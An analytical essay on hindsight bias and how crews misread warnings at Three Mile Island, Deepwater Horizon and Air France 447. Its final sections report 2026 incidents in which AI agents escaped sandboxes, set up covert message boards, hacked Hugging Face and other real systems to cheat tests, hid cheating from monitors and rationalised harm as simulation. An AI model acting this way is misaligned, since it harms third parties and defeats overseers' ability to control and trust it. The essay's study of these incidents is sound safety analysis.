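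Outcome bias is a separate error, in which people judge the decision itself by how it turned out, even when they know the exact odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students 15 medical cases to rate from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that killed 8% of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher after a success than after a failure. Of the eight students questioned afterwards, seven said outcomes should not count, but those seven also showed the bias.

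The students might have suspected that the physician knew something they didn't, so Baron and Hershey also used bets settled by a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the decision to take an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200 at 7.5 on average if the bet won, and −6.5 if it lost. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the first medical experiment with 692 people and again found that the outcome affected how people rated the decision.

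Baron and Hershey accept that a bad outcome is fair evidence of a bad decision when the judge cannot tell what the decision maker knew. That justification for judging by outcome is weak for the Macondo well, because the pressure readings survive.

### Local rationality and normal accidents

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, argues that people do what makes sense to them given their goals, knowledge and focus of attention at the time, which he calls local rationality. An investigator who accepts this tries to reconstruct the situation as the crew saw it, rather than only listing what they missed. By this standard, the operators at Three Mile Island acted fairly reasonably, because their training, their written procedure and the valve light all supported the same wrong conclusion.

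The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that small failures in some systems combine in ways nobody can foresee, and that the parts are so tightly coupled that trouble spreads before anyone can step in. He called accidents in such systems "normal" because they are bound to happen sooner or later. Three Mile Island was his leading example. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add complexity.

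Local rationality, the idea that people's actions make sense to them at the time, applies to nearly any decision, including a careless one. It can explain why a crew misread a warning sign, but it doesn't settle whether the mistake was excusable. That depends on what a competent person with the same training and readings would have done, and on how easily the crew could have checked its interpretation.

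Perrow's argument fails where somebody foresaw the combination, as somebody did at Three Mile Island. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island reports that thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote a memo about an earlier event in which operators had mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling. He warned that the same mistake could cause a very serious accident in other circumstances and urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but it sent none. Since the memo predates the accident, hindsight about Three Mile Island cannot have influenced it. Still, large companies produce many warnings about dangers that never materialise, and investigators look only for the ones that came true.

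### What the inquiries and courts decided

Other investigations of Three Mile Island had named "operator error" as the fundamental cause. The President's Commission accepted that the operators' actions were the major factor in making the accident serious. But it traced those actions to poor training, confusing procedures, a badly designed control room and a failure to pass on lessons, and it held the utility, its suppliers and the regulator responsible. It concluded that so many deficiencies made such an accident "eventually inevitable". Hindsight bias produces just this kind of statement, but this one has independent support because valves of the same kind had already stuck open nine times.

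The US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana was much harder on the people at Macondo. In 2014 it assigned 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton, the cement contractor, whose technician had also been monitoring the well. The judge was alert to hindsight. He noted that an investigator has static data and plenty of time, while the crew watched figures scroll across a screen, and he graded the signs separately:

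| Sign on April 20, 2010 | Court's view |
|---|---|
| 1,400 psi on the drill pipe at the end of the test | Ruled out a pass |
| Rise of 100 psi, 9:01 to 9:08 p.m. | A prudent person might have missed it |
| Rise of 246 psi with the pumps off, 9:08 to 9:14 p.m. | Debatable, but the crew should have noticed and investigated |
| Pressure building with all pumps off, from 9:31 p.m. | The crew should already have been checking for flow and closing the well |

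The court found that Don Vidrine and Mark Hafle, the engineer he telephoned in Houston, had acted recklessly over the test. Contradictory results count as a failure, which left little room for an honest mistake. Both men had reason to be suspicious because the well had been troublesome throughout, and repeating the test would have cost very little compared with a blowout. In law, a person can be reckless without realising the danger if he knows facts that would have alerted a reasonable person in his position. The finding therefore doesn't rule out that Vidrine sincerely believed the well was sealed.

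Transocean's crew had accepted the same test, but the court called their conduct only negligent. BP had the final say, its mistakes were spread over a longer period, and there is no evidence that Vidrine told the crew about Hafle's objection.

Some of this evidence comes from memory. Hafle described the telephone call to BP's investigators in July 2010, when everyone knew what the pressure had meant. Vidrine also said only after the blowout that the results had looked "squirrely", and the judge relied on that remark on the condition that it reflected what Vidrine had believed that night. The 1,400 psi reading doesn't depend on anyone's memory, and it is most of the evidence that the signs were clear at the time.

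The criminal cases against the two well site leaders mostly failed. In 2012 prosecutors charged Vidrine and Bob Kaluza with manslaughter over the eleven deaths and with a pollution offence. The courts dismissed half of the manslaughter counts, and prosecutors dropped the rest in 2015. Vidrine pleaded guilty to the pollution misdemeanour and received ten months' probation. A jury acquitted Kaluza of the same charge in 2016. These outcomes don't contradict the civil ruling, since a criminal conviction requires much stronger proof.

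French judges have disagreed about Air France 447. According to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026), investigating judges dismissed the case against Airbus and Air France in 2019, a higher court sent it to trial in 2021, and the trial court acquitted both companies in April 2023. On May 21, 2026, the appeal court convicted both of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum.

In 2023, the court found some "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). The appeal court did find a causal link. According to the Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026), it faulted Airbus for providing no cockpit message that named the cause of the failure, not yet having introduced its later stall recovery procedure, underestimating the danger of probe failures, and being slow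 to inform airlines. It faulted Air France for training its pilots inadequately and giving too little weight to similar incidents that its own crews reported in 2008 and 2009.

The judges rejected the defence that the pilots' errors alone had caused the crash. AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) quotes the ruling that the companies were "solely and entirely responsible". This is a stronger claim than the list of faults supports, since each fault is said to have contributed indirectly but certainly. The presiding judge called the crash "a disaster waiting to happen". In *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation, which reviews points of law, and said the ruling contradicts the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecutors' own submissions.

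These verdicts are a poor measure of how clear the signs were. The French courts reached opposite verdicts on the same accident, and they disagreed mainly about whether the companies' mistakes had caused it, which is a separate question from what the pilots could have understood.

### Other crews, similar signs

Fischhoff could measure hindsight bias because one of his groups did not know the outcome. For the accidents, the closest equivalent is crews who saw similar signs on other days.

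A relief valve that stuck open at Davis-Besse on September 24, 1977, prompted the engineer's memo. The operators there also cut back the emergency water. That two separate crews made the same mistake about the water level strongly suggests that their training and procedures were at fault. But the Davis-Besse crew found the open valve in about 20 minutes, compared with 2 hours and 22 minutes at Three Mile Island, so operators could work out that the valve was open. The Davis-Besse crew was also luckier than the Three Mile Island crew, because its reactor was at 9% of full power and there was much less heat to damage the core while they looked.

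The incident most like Macondo happened on another Transocean rig, the Sedco 711, in the North Sea in December 2009. The crew ran a negative pressure test, accepted the result and began replacing mud with seawater. The tested barrier then failed, oil and gas entered the well, and mud reached the rig floor before the crew closed the well. In an internal presentation, Transocean gave the lesson as "tested barriers can fail" and described the crew's view of the risk as "blinkered" by the good test. The National Commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill found that neither the presentation nor a later advisory had reached the Deepwater Horizon.

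On Sedco 711, as at Macondo, a trained crew missed the early signs of flow after a test had reassured them. This makes the last hour and a half at Macondo easier to understand. It does little to excuse the misreading of the Macondo test, because the crew there had to explain away a pressure of 1,400 psi that had no equivalent on Sedco 711.

The French investigators of the Air France 447 crash reviewed 13 earlier airspeed failures on Airbus A330s and A340s at cruising altitude. The stall warning sounded in most of them, but many crews disbelieved it, and few followed the procedure for unreliable speed. None lost control, and their altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet unless they chose to descend. The pilots of Air France 447 were therefore unusual in holding the nose up, but not in doubting the alarm or neglecting the procedure. Distrusting the warning did the other crews no harm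 because their aircraft were not close to a sustained stall, so someone who assessed them by the outcome would credit them with better judgement than they had shown.

Thirteen safe flights are also limited evidence that the situation was easy to handle. If one in ten such failures ended in a crash, 13 in a row would still end safely about a quarter of the time.

Qantas flight 32 shows that people can cope with a flood of alarms. On November 4, 2010, an engine on the Airbus A380 burst shortly after take-off from Singapore, and fragments cut through wiring, fuel and hydraulic systems. Dozens of messages appeared on the screens. The crew kept the aircraft in a holding pattern and spent about 50 minutes working through the procedures. They did not follow an instruction to transfer fuel, because they doubted that the damaged fuel system was sound. All 469 people aboard survived.

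A flood of alarms does not always lead a crew to misread them, but this crew had unusual advantages. Five pilots happened to be in the cockpit, so some could fly while others read the messages. They had heard the engine fail and knew that something had broken. Most importantly, the aircraft remained flyable, which gave them time to check whether each message was true. By contrast, Air France 447 had two pilots in the cockpit when its speed readings failed, and the continuous stall warning began 46 seconds later.

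## What has made warnings harder to misread?

The Qantas crew coped partly because they had five pilots and plenty of time. After Three Mile Island, Deepwater Horizon and Air France 447, regulators and companies changed instruments, alarms, procedures and staffing so that later crews would depend less on such luck. Evidence that the changes work is limited, because severe accidents are rare and many of the changes were made at the same time.

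American reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years by the time of Three Mile Island, and have since run for more than 4,000 without another accident that badly damaged a core. The difference suggests a large improvement but could be due to chance. If the risk had never changed, a single such accident in those 4,400 reactor-years would have had about a 1 in 11 chance of falling in the first 400. Even if the improvement is real, we cannot tell from the accident record which change produced it. Smaller incidents in which the new measures were used are more informative.

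### Measuring the state itself

The relief-valve light at Three Mile Island showed only the command sent to the valve. After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required reactors to show the actual position of these valves in the control room. The NRC's *Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves* describes this requirement. Pressurised water reactors got an acoustic monitor that responds to flow in the pipe below the relief valve, so a valve stuck open no longer looks the same as a closed one.

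An emergency on June 9, 1985, tested the new indicator at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a relief valve had stuck open in 1977. According to NRC's *Davis-Besse Loss of All Feedwater Event of June 9, 1985*, the plant lost all its feedwater and both steam generators boiled dry. The relief valve opened three times, and the third time it did not close when it should have. The new indicator light was on a wall several feet from the control panel, and the operator did not look at it. The plant also had a safety parameter display, which was added after Three Mile Island to summarise the most important readings on one screen, but both of its channels were out of order.

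That left the operator with the pressurizer's pressure gauge. The pressure looked steady, so he assumed that the valve had closed, the same mistake as in 1979. But he shut the block valve as a precaution. The NRC credited his training, which since Three Mile Island had made operators wary of this valve. He did not need a correct diagnosis, because he knew that the valve was prone to sticking and that closing the block valve had little downside.

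The NRC considered making the block valve close automatically but decided against it, because a stray electrical signal could have shut the valve in an emergency when the operators needed the relief path open. Other changes had already made the relief valve open less often. For example, reactors had been set to shut down at a lower pressure, and the relief valve had been set to open at a higher one.

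The safety displays also caused problems. In a 1985 survey of six plants, two had no working display although they had told the NRC that they met the requirement, and three had displays that were out of service too often. Some displays gave information that could mislead operators. To estimate the risk, NRC analysts made the deliberately pessimistic assumption that a misleading display would make operators a hundred times more likely to overlook relevant alarms. The concern was reasonable, since operators may trust a summary screen more than the gauges behind it.

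Instruments to measure the water in the core took longer. The NRC set a deadline of January 1, 1982, for new equipment to detect inadequate core cooling, but its staff then recommended a further delay for systems that measure the water level in the reactor vessel.

The principle of direct measurement remains in the newest rules. In 2026 the NRC published Part 53, an optional licensing route that is less prescriptive than the existing ones, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). Its section on plant staff and control rooms, eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, still requires direct indication of whether important relief valves are open or closed.

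The BEA recommended that European and American regulators consider requiring an angle-of-attack display. Air France 447's captain might still have overlooked one, as the operator at Davis-Besse overlooked a light on the wall. The sensors can also fail. In 2018 and 2019, false angle-of-attack readings led automatic controls on two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft to push the nose down repeatedly, and both crashed. Pilots can at least compare a displayed reading with other instruments before they act on it.

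### Fewer alarms, ranked by importance

The two main guides to alarm design in industrial plants are EEMUA 191, first published in 1999 by EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, and the American standard ISA-18.2. Their central remedy is rationalisation, in which engineers review every alarm, keep those that require the operator to act, and rank them by priority.

The guides also give alarm flood a numerical definition. IChemE's *Lead process safety metrics*, from the Institution of Chemical Engineers, draws on both and puts the start of a flood at more than ten alarms in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. IChemE's *Alarm management practical guide* (2021) and Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers*, from a maker of control systems, list targets that the control room at Three Mile Island would have missed by a wide margin:

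| Measure | Target | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms in the first ten minutes of an upset | Fewer than 10 | More than 100 in the first few minutes |
| Alarms that stay lit | Fewer than 5 or 10, depending on the guide | Never fewer than 52 alarms showing, according to a shift supervisor |
| Priority | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | No ranking |

Another target is that alarm floods should take up less than 1% of the reporting period, or about seven hours in a 30-day month. A plant could have an alarm flood that lasted as long as the leak at Three Mile Island and still meet this target, so the limit on alarms in the first ten minutes matters more in an emergency.

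The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) warns that meeting the targets may mean cutting the number of alarms by a factor of ten, and that companies struggle to do this without leaving operators less aware of the plant's condition. Removing or delaying an alarm also risks more misses. In a student project that compared two companies' alarm records with the standards, Hills found that rapidly repeating alarms distorted the performance figures.

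These figures measure how much an operator has to read, which is easier to count than correct responses. The IChemE guide also lists a more relevant measure, the number of incidents in which the alarm system played a part, but gives no target for it. Accident investigations provide some evidence that alarm rationalisation helps. After a gas well in Oklahoma blew out on January 22, 2018, killing five workers, the US Chemical Safety Board listed the lack of alarm rationalisation among the contributing factors, according to the consultancy exida. This finding cannot show that better alarms would have prevented the blowout.

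EEMUA released a fourth edition of its guide in December 2024. According to Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024), the new edition mainly arranges the material more clearly. It also uses terms that match the latest standards and adds advice on remote sites.

### Procedures that do not need a diagnosis

At Three Mile Island, the crew had to identify the type of accident before they could choose the right emergency procedure. With a symptom-based procedure, operators can respond to a reading without first identifying its cause.

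In April 1979, the NRC told plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors when they could stop emergency injection after low pressure had started it. In most cases, the pumps had to have run for 20 minutes, and the water in the primary circuit had to be at least 50°F below its boiling point at the current pressure. An hour into the Three Mile Island accident, the pressure was about 1,100 psi, at which water boils at roughly 557°F, so the new rule would have required the crew to keep injecting until the water was below about 507°F. By following it, they could have saved the core even if they were wrong about the relief valve and the pressurizer.

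A bad procedure would mislead every crew that followed it, so the NRC also checked the analysis behind the new procedures. NRC's *Operating Procedures* describes how the agency ran its own computer analyses of selected accidents and compared them with reactor manufacturers' methods.

Operators still have to recognise the symptom. At Davis-Besse in 1985, the procedure for two dry steam generators was to pump water into the primary circuit and let it out through the relief valve, which cools the core but releases radioactive water into the reactor building. The operators did not need to know why the generators were dry to follow this procedure, but they did not follow it because they did not know that the generators were dry. The NRC blamed the broken safety display and poor steam generator instruments.

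Pilots' stall training changed in a similar way. Procedures like Air France's had called for full thrust and a lower nose together. From 2010, aircraft manufacturers and regulators replaced them with a recovery in which the pilot lowers the nose first, then adds thrust as needed. The pilot does this at the first sign of a stall, either the warning or buffet, without working out what led to it. Since 2019, American airlines have also had to train pilots in full stalls in a simulator, whereas earlier training usually stopped at the first warning.

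This order makes sense because thrust alone may not reduce the angle of attack. At cruising altitude, a pilot who responds to a false alarm usually loses some height, but ignoring a real one can lead to a crash. Airliners stall too rarely for anyone to tell from accident counts how much the change has helped. It also would not have helped a pilot who never noticed the alarm.

### A pass mark set before the test

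The crew of the Deepwater Horizon had no written description of a successful negative pressure test, and the plan for the test kept changing. *Negative Test Protocols*, a collection published by the US offshore safety regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, includes six BP planning documents dated April 12 to 20, 2010. BP sent the last two to the rig on the day of the test, one at 10:43 a.m. and the other at 3:36 p.m., after the crew had begun preparing.

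Federal rules now require the negative pressure test. The 2012 version, *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations on the Outer Continental Shelf* (Federal Register, 2012), limited the requirement to certain wells, including those with a blowout preventer on the seabed, as at Macondo. The current text, *Well Operations and Equipment* (eCFR), makes companies submit the test procedure and the criteria for success for approval with their drilling permit application, and get fresh approval to change either. Like airlines' stabilised-approach gates, this sets the standard before anyone has a reason to want the well to pass.

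The rule also names pressure build-up and observed flow as signs of a failed test, and a company that sees either must investigate immediately. The pressure on the Deepwater Horizon's drill pipe would clearly have qualified. However, the company has to notify the regulator and get approval for a retest only if its own investigation confirms a failure. A crew that believed in the bladder effect could still investigate and conclude that nothing was wrong. An automatic call to an engineer ashore, before the crew settles on an explanation, would address this problem better than a longer list of signs.

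Regulators consolidated the wider rules on well control in 2016, loosened some in 2019 and tightened some again in 2023. Harvard EELP's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule* (2026) cites reports that the bureau had granted 1,700 waivers before the 2019 revision, so the written rules may overstate what companies had to do. In February 2026 the bureau proposed further changes (Federal Register, 2026). These would reduce some of the paperwork and give companies 120 days instead of 90 to start investigating a failed blowout preventer, but would not change the negative-test requirements.

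Enforcing a rule may matter more than how it is worded. In July 2026 the Interior Department merged its two offshore bureaus, which critics say reverses an important reform made after the Deepwater Horizon disaster (Stevenson 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). It is too early to tell whether the merger will affect how closely inspectors check tests.

Companies must document every negative pressure test and give the results to the regulator on request. A study of those records could provide better evidence without waiting for another blowout, by counting how often the first readings looked wrong and examining what the crews did next.

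### An adviser who does not share the diagnosis

At Three Mile Island, a newcomer spotted the open valve. After the accident, the NRC required plants to have a shift technical advisor, someone with engineering training who could help the operators understand a complicated accident. The advisor was supposed to assess the whole plant while the operators worked the controls.

NRC's *The Role of Shift Technical Advisors and Importance of Reporting Operational Events* (1981) described early faults in how plants ran the shift technical advisor programme, and the agency believed these faults were fairly widespread. During the 1985 event at Davis-Besse, the advisor was on call and had to be able to reach the control room within ten minutes. Nobody asked for his help, and the event was essentially over when he arrived.

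A year later, the NRC found only three plants without an advisor on shift and dropped the matter. But a 1991 survey of 111 reactor units found that 79 had a dedicated advisor, who at 20 of those units was only on call. Partlow (1992) sent these results to the owner of the Vermont Yankee plant in *Collateral Duties of Shift Engineer (Shift Technical Adviser) as Fire Brigade Leader*. Many advisors trained separately from the crews they were supposed to help, and at several plants the staff seemed to lack confidence in them.

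The NRC preferred to give the advisor's job to one of the senior operators, as the other 32 units did. A senior operator knows the plant, trains with the crew and is easier for them to believe. But in an emergency, the crew could lose a senior operator just when it needed one to direct the work or read out procedures, and the advisor could get other tasks that left little time for assessing the plant. An advisor with a second job may also have to respond to the same event they need to assess. Vermont Yankee wanted its advisor to lead the fire brigade. The NRC staff considered this incompatible with the role but took no further action while they reviewed their policy.

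A critic of the combined role told the NRC that the advisor would lose an independent, "diverse" perspective. He compared the advisor to a flight engineer and cited the Air Florida crash, where the cockpit had no flight engineer. This objection is hard to avoid entirely, because training with the crew makes an advisor more credible to them but probably also more likely to see the plant as they do.

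The newest rules leave more of this choice to the plant. Part 53 requires engineering expertise to be available to the operators at all times, for situations that their procedures and training do not cover. Under the NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026), the expert may be off site. The guidance cites NuScale, a small-reactor design for which the NRC staff had already accepted a crew without a dedicated advisor. The staff relied partly on a control-room test and partly on the design, which requires fewer operator actions and gives operators ample time to ask for help.

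A remote expert may be more independent than one who has spent the night in the control room, but less well informed. When Don Vidrine phoned Mark Hafle from the Deepwater Horizon, Hafle doubted the test result but accepted Vidrine's assurance. Under the 2026 guidance, NRC reviewers are to check how quickly the expert would respond and what plant information the expert could access. An expert with that access can check the readings directly instead of relying on the crew's account, but someone still has to decide to call the expert.

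## How did OpenAI and Anthropic read early signs of trouble in their own models?

Both companies first mistook signs of misalignment for more ordinary problems. From May to early July 2026, OpenAI's staff saw some of its AI models break the rules of their training and testing. The staff let one test continue, later repaired a server, and recognised the larger problem only after the models had broken into another company's systems. Anthropic then searched its own records, found similar break-ins, and blamed them mainly on a faulty test set-up, an explanation it withdrew about six weeks later.

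### OpenAI's signals before the breach

The models were working as agents, using software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. One of OpenAI's tests, ExploitGym, measures how well an agent can find and exploit software flaws. The agents ran in sandboxes, which are isolated computers that should have kept them off the internet. They also ran without some of the safeguards OpenAI builds into its products. They could download software packages from an internal server, and they learned to use it for other purposes.

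The trouble began during training. On May 12 an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the server asking whether other agents had it. Others found the note and added their own, so agents that should have been working separately now had a message board. By May 26 some of them had also used the server to reach the internet. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives the dates on which its staff noticed something:

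| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team noticed an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident still did not know about the message board |
| June 27 | A security tool warned of scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
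| July 5 | The server had failed under the agents' activity, and responders found signs of an administrator-level break-in | They took the server offline, blocked the known flaw and rebuilt it; the tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 17 | Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A security tool warned of unusual activity linked to the server | Responders investigated and stopped the tests |

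OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13, looking for answers to their test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

The June 27 alert was ambiguous on its own, because agents in a hacking test can be expected to scan networks whether or not anything is wrong. But the responders had also found agents using a package server to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network, and the test called for neither. OpenAI doesn't explain the on-call advice or say how many similar alerts proved harmless, so it is hard to judge how poor the advice was at the time.

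The costs of the two possible mistakes are easier to judge. Suppose a pause would have cost $100,000 in delay, and a break-in that it prevented would have cost $10 million. Pausing would then have been worthwhile if the chance of such a break-in was above about 1%.

The evidence on July 5 was much stronger, and the staff acted on it within hours. They treated the problem as a flaw in the server, so they blocked the flaw, reported it to the software's maker and rebuilt the server, which also happened to erase the message board. These repairs were sensible, but they did nothing about the agents' tendency to look for routes to the internet. On July 8, the day after the tests resumed, agents reached the internet another way and built a new message board. Some of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was in use. OpenAI later reviewed one of that model's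 training runs and found that the model had probed its surroundings more often as training went on, and that training had sometimes rewarded it for doing so.

The team that saw the message board in May, the responders who found it in June and the leaders who dealt with the server in July don't seem to have combined their observations. Each group therefore judged its own sign starting from a probability of trouble close to the base rate, although the three signs together were much stronger evidence.

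OpenAI and Hugging Face quickly recognized what had happened once they combined the evidence each had gathered independently. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the break-in, and OpenAI's server had turned up in its investigation.

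### "Could have" and "should have"

In its August 26 technical report, OpenAI wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI used "should have" instead, conceding that staff ought to have responded earlier, not just that they could have. The blog post also lists weak escalation of early warnings among the causes. But it omits the June 27 alert, the only known occasion before the breach when staff considered stopping the test and decided against it.

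Clearer signs were available in the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before or between its actions. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. It went ahead after another agent posted approval on the message board, though that agent had no authority to give it. Other agents read the board, called what was happening unethical and declined to take part. Nobody at OpenAI read this reasoning in time, because the software that monitors chains of thought did not run on these tests, so OpenAI lacked this evidence rather than misreading it.

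OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This may be optimistic, because OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made the estimate and had tuned the monitoring used in its retrospective reviews to catch this kind of behaviour.

The company also now requires responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If they are unsure, they have to pause, much as the rule for pressure tests on oil wells treats an inconclusive result as a failure. The new requirement might not have stopped the run on June 27, because the alert would first have had to count as severe, and someone who expects scanning in a hacking test might well have called it a false positive.

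### The German wiki

OpenAI's agents had also been using a public website, DseWiki, as a message board that spring. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the site, a German-language wiki for programmers, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) explains that the agents were doing timed web-search tasks in an environment that should have let them read the internet but not write to it. They made their first successful edit on May 24, according to tbreak, and their activity rose sharply in June.

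Outside researchers reconstructed the episode from the wiki's edit history and published their findings on September 4. In *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website as a message*, Nolan (2026) reports more than 15,000 edits, in which agents shared ways to cheat on their tasks and hide this from human monitors. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a way for the others to carry on. The activity later stopped abruptly after visits to the site from addresses linked to OpenAI, which the researchers took as a sign that staff had found out and intervened. In *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Reuters reporters Seetharaman and Satter wrote that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept it quiet. OpenAI did not say when it learned of the episode, but denied that its lawyers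 had pressured employees to keep silent.

OpenAI said the episode was a case of misalignment, similar to others it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for reporting such cases. Gizmodo quotes the company as saying that standards were overdue for sharing "misalignment incidents, not just misalignment properties of our models". AI developers already publish research on their models' tendencies, often long after the behaviour occurred and without describing each instance. Security incidents are handled differently because there are victims to notify and sometimes legal deadlines to meet. OpenAI treated the wiki as another example of a known tendency, and therefore as a research matter.

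The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* gives this some support, arguing that misalignment with no security incident and no measurable harm does not fit the European Union's reporting categories either. But the wiki's moderators had to clean up thousands of unwanted edits. And after July, OpenAI knew that agents using a very similar message board had gone on to break into another company, which was reason to take the wiki incident seriously whatever category it belonged in. OpenAI did report the incident to the European Commission, which confirmed this on September 7 but would not say when it had received the report.

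OpenAI published a reporting framework later that month, along with six more cases. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company's admission that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". In one case, a version of OpenAI's Astra model in training left notes telling its future self to disregard its normal constraints and feel no obligation to be subservient, and it did this 27 times. In another, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, left notes about concealing mistakes from the people overseeing it.

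The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI still chooses what to disclose. Readers also can't tell much about how common a behaviour is from counts like the 27 notes unless they know how many training runs or tasks the company searched. An OpenAI researcher called the notes relatively infrequent, which may be true, but outsiders can't work out a base rate from that.

Outsiders have had limited opportunities to investigate. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. Nolan reports that OpenAI limited their review to roughly the week of the breach and gave them only a few days on site. The review therefore left out the signals of May and June, which bear most directly on whether the company should have acted sooner.

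### Anthropic's first reading

OpenAI's July 21 disclosure of the breach prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had reached the internet and broken into real organisations' systems. In August it found a fourth, which had happened in January. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident with Claude Mythos 5 from its own testing.

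All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. Claude had to retrieve hidden text from a fictional target. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access.

| Model | What it did | How its reasoning described the target | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and used credentials leaked by one of them | Simulated | The session timed out |
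| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system after its own target shut down | Simulated, and finally real | The model stopped |
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | Real, but part of the exercise | In the run studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into another party's system after failing to abandon the task | Part of the exercise | The model reached its length limit |

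Anthropic first interpreted the incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, before it had found the Opus 4.6 incident. It considered them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that runs a model in a test. The models had been told that there was no internet, and hacking exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target was not clear evidence of a real one. Anthropic also saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The newest of the three models had stopped once it recognised a real company. This made Anthropic somewhat optimistic, but it warned against drawing conclusions from so few cases.

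By August 31, Anthropic had partly revised its assessment. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* blames operational security but adds two alignment problems, "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to take harmful actions. In its full reassessment on September 9, Anthropic concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning, its term for interpreting evidence selectively to justify continuing, and recklessness, a readiness to keep working on a task even when this could do harm.

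The facts of the three incidents had hardly changed. In July Anthropic had relied mainly on the models' chains of thought, in which they repeatedly called the internet a simulation. It now accepted that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. A chain of thought is only indirect evidence of what a model believes, just as the light at Three Mile Island was only indirect evidence of the valve's position.

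### Testing what Mythos 5 wrote

Anthropic's researchers showed the tool results from the incident, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified its surroundings as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

That comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The fresh copies saw each result without the earlier context. That context included the instruction that there was no internet, which gave Mythos 5 a good reason to expect a simulation. The fresh copies were also answering a direct question that Mythos 5 rarely raised. Training may have strengthened the expectation, since many of Anthropic's training environments are simulated.

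Still, enough evidence should overturn even a strong expectation. Suppose the odds that the internet was real started at 1 to 999, and each independent sign was three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Seven such signs would raise the odds to 2,187 to 999, or slightly more than 2 to 1. Mythos 5 avoided this conclusion by assuming a more elaborate simulation. For example, when security companies' scanners installed its package, it described them as scripted actors in the exercise. A perfect copy of the internet would explain every sign, but it is extremely unlikely that anyone would build one for a hacking exercise.

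The researchers cut the transcript off at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. That share fell to about 15% by its 250th action and was close to zero when it published the package, around action 1,400, even though the evidence that the internet was real had been growing all that time.

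Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question was described as private (27% of the time, compared with 13% otherwise). When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it went back to claiming certainty in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. But the wording of a question can change a model's answer considerably, so these figures are better evidence of inconsistency than of what the model believed.

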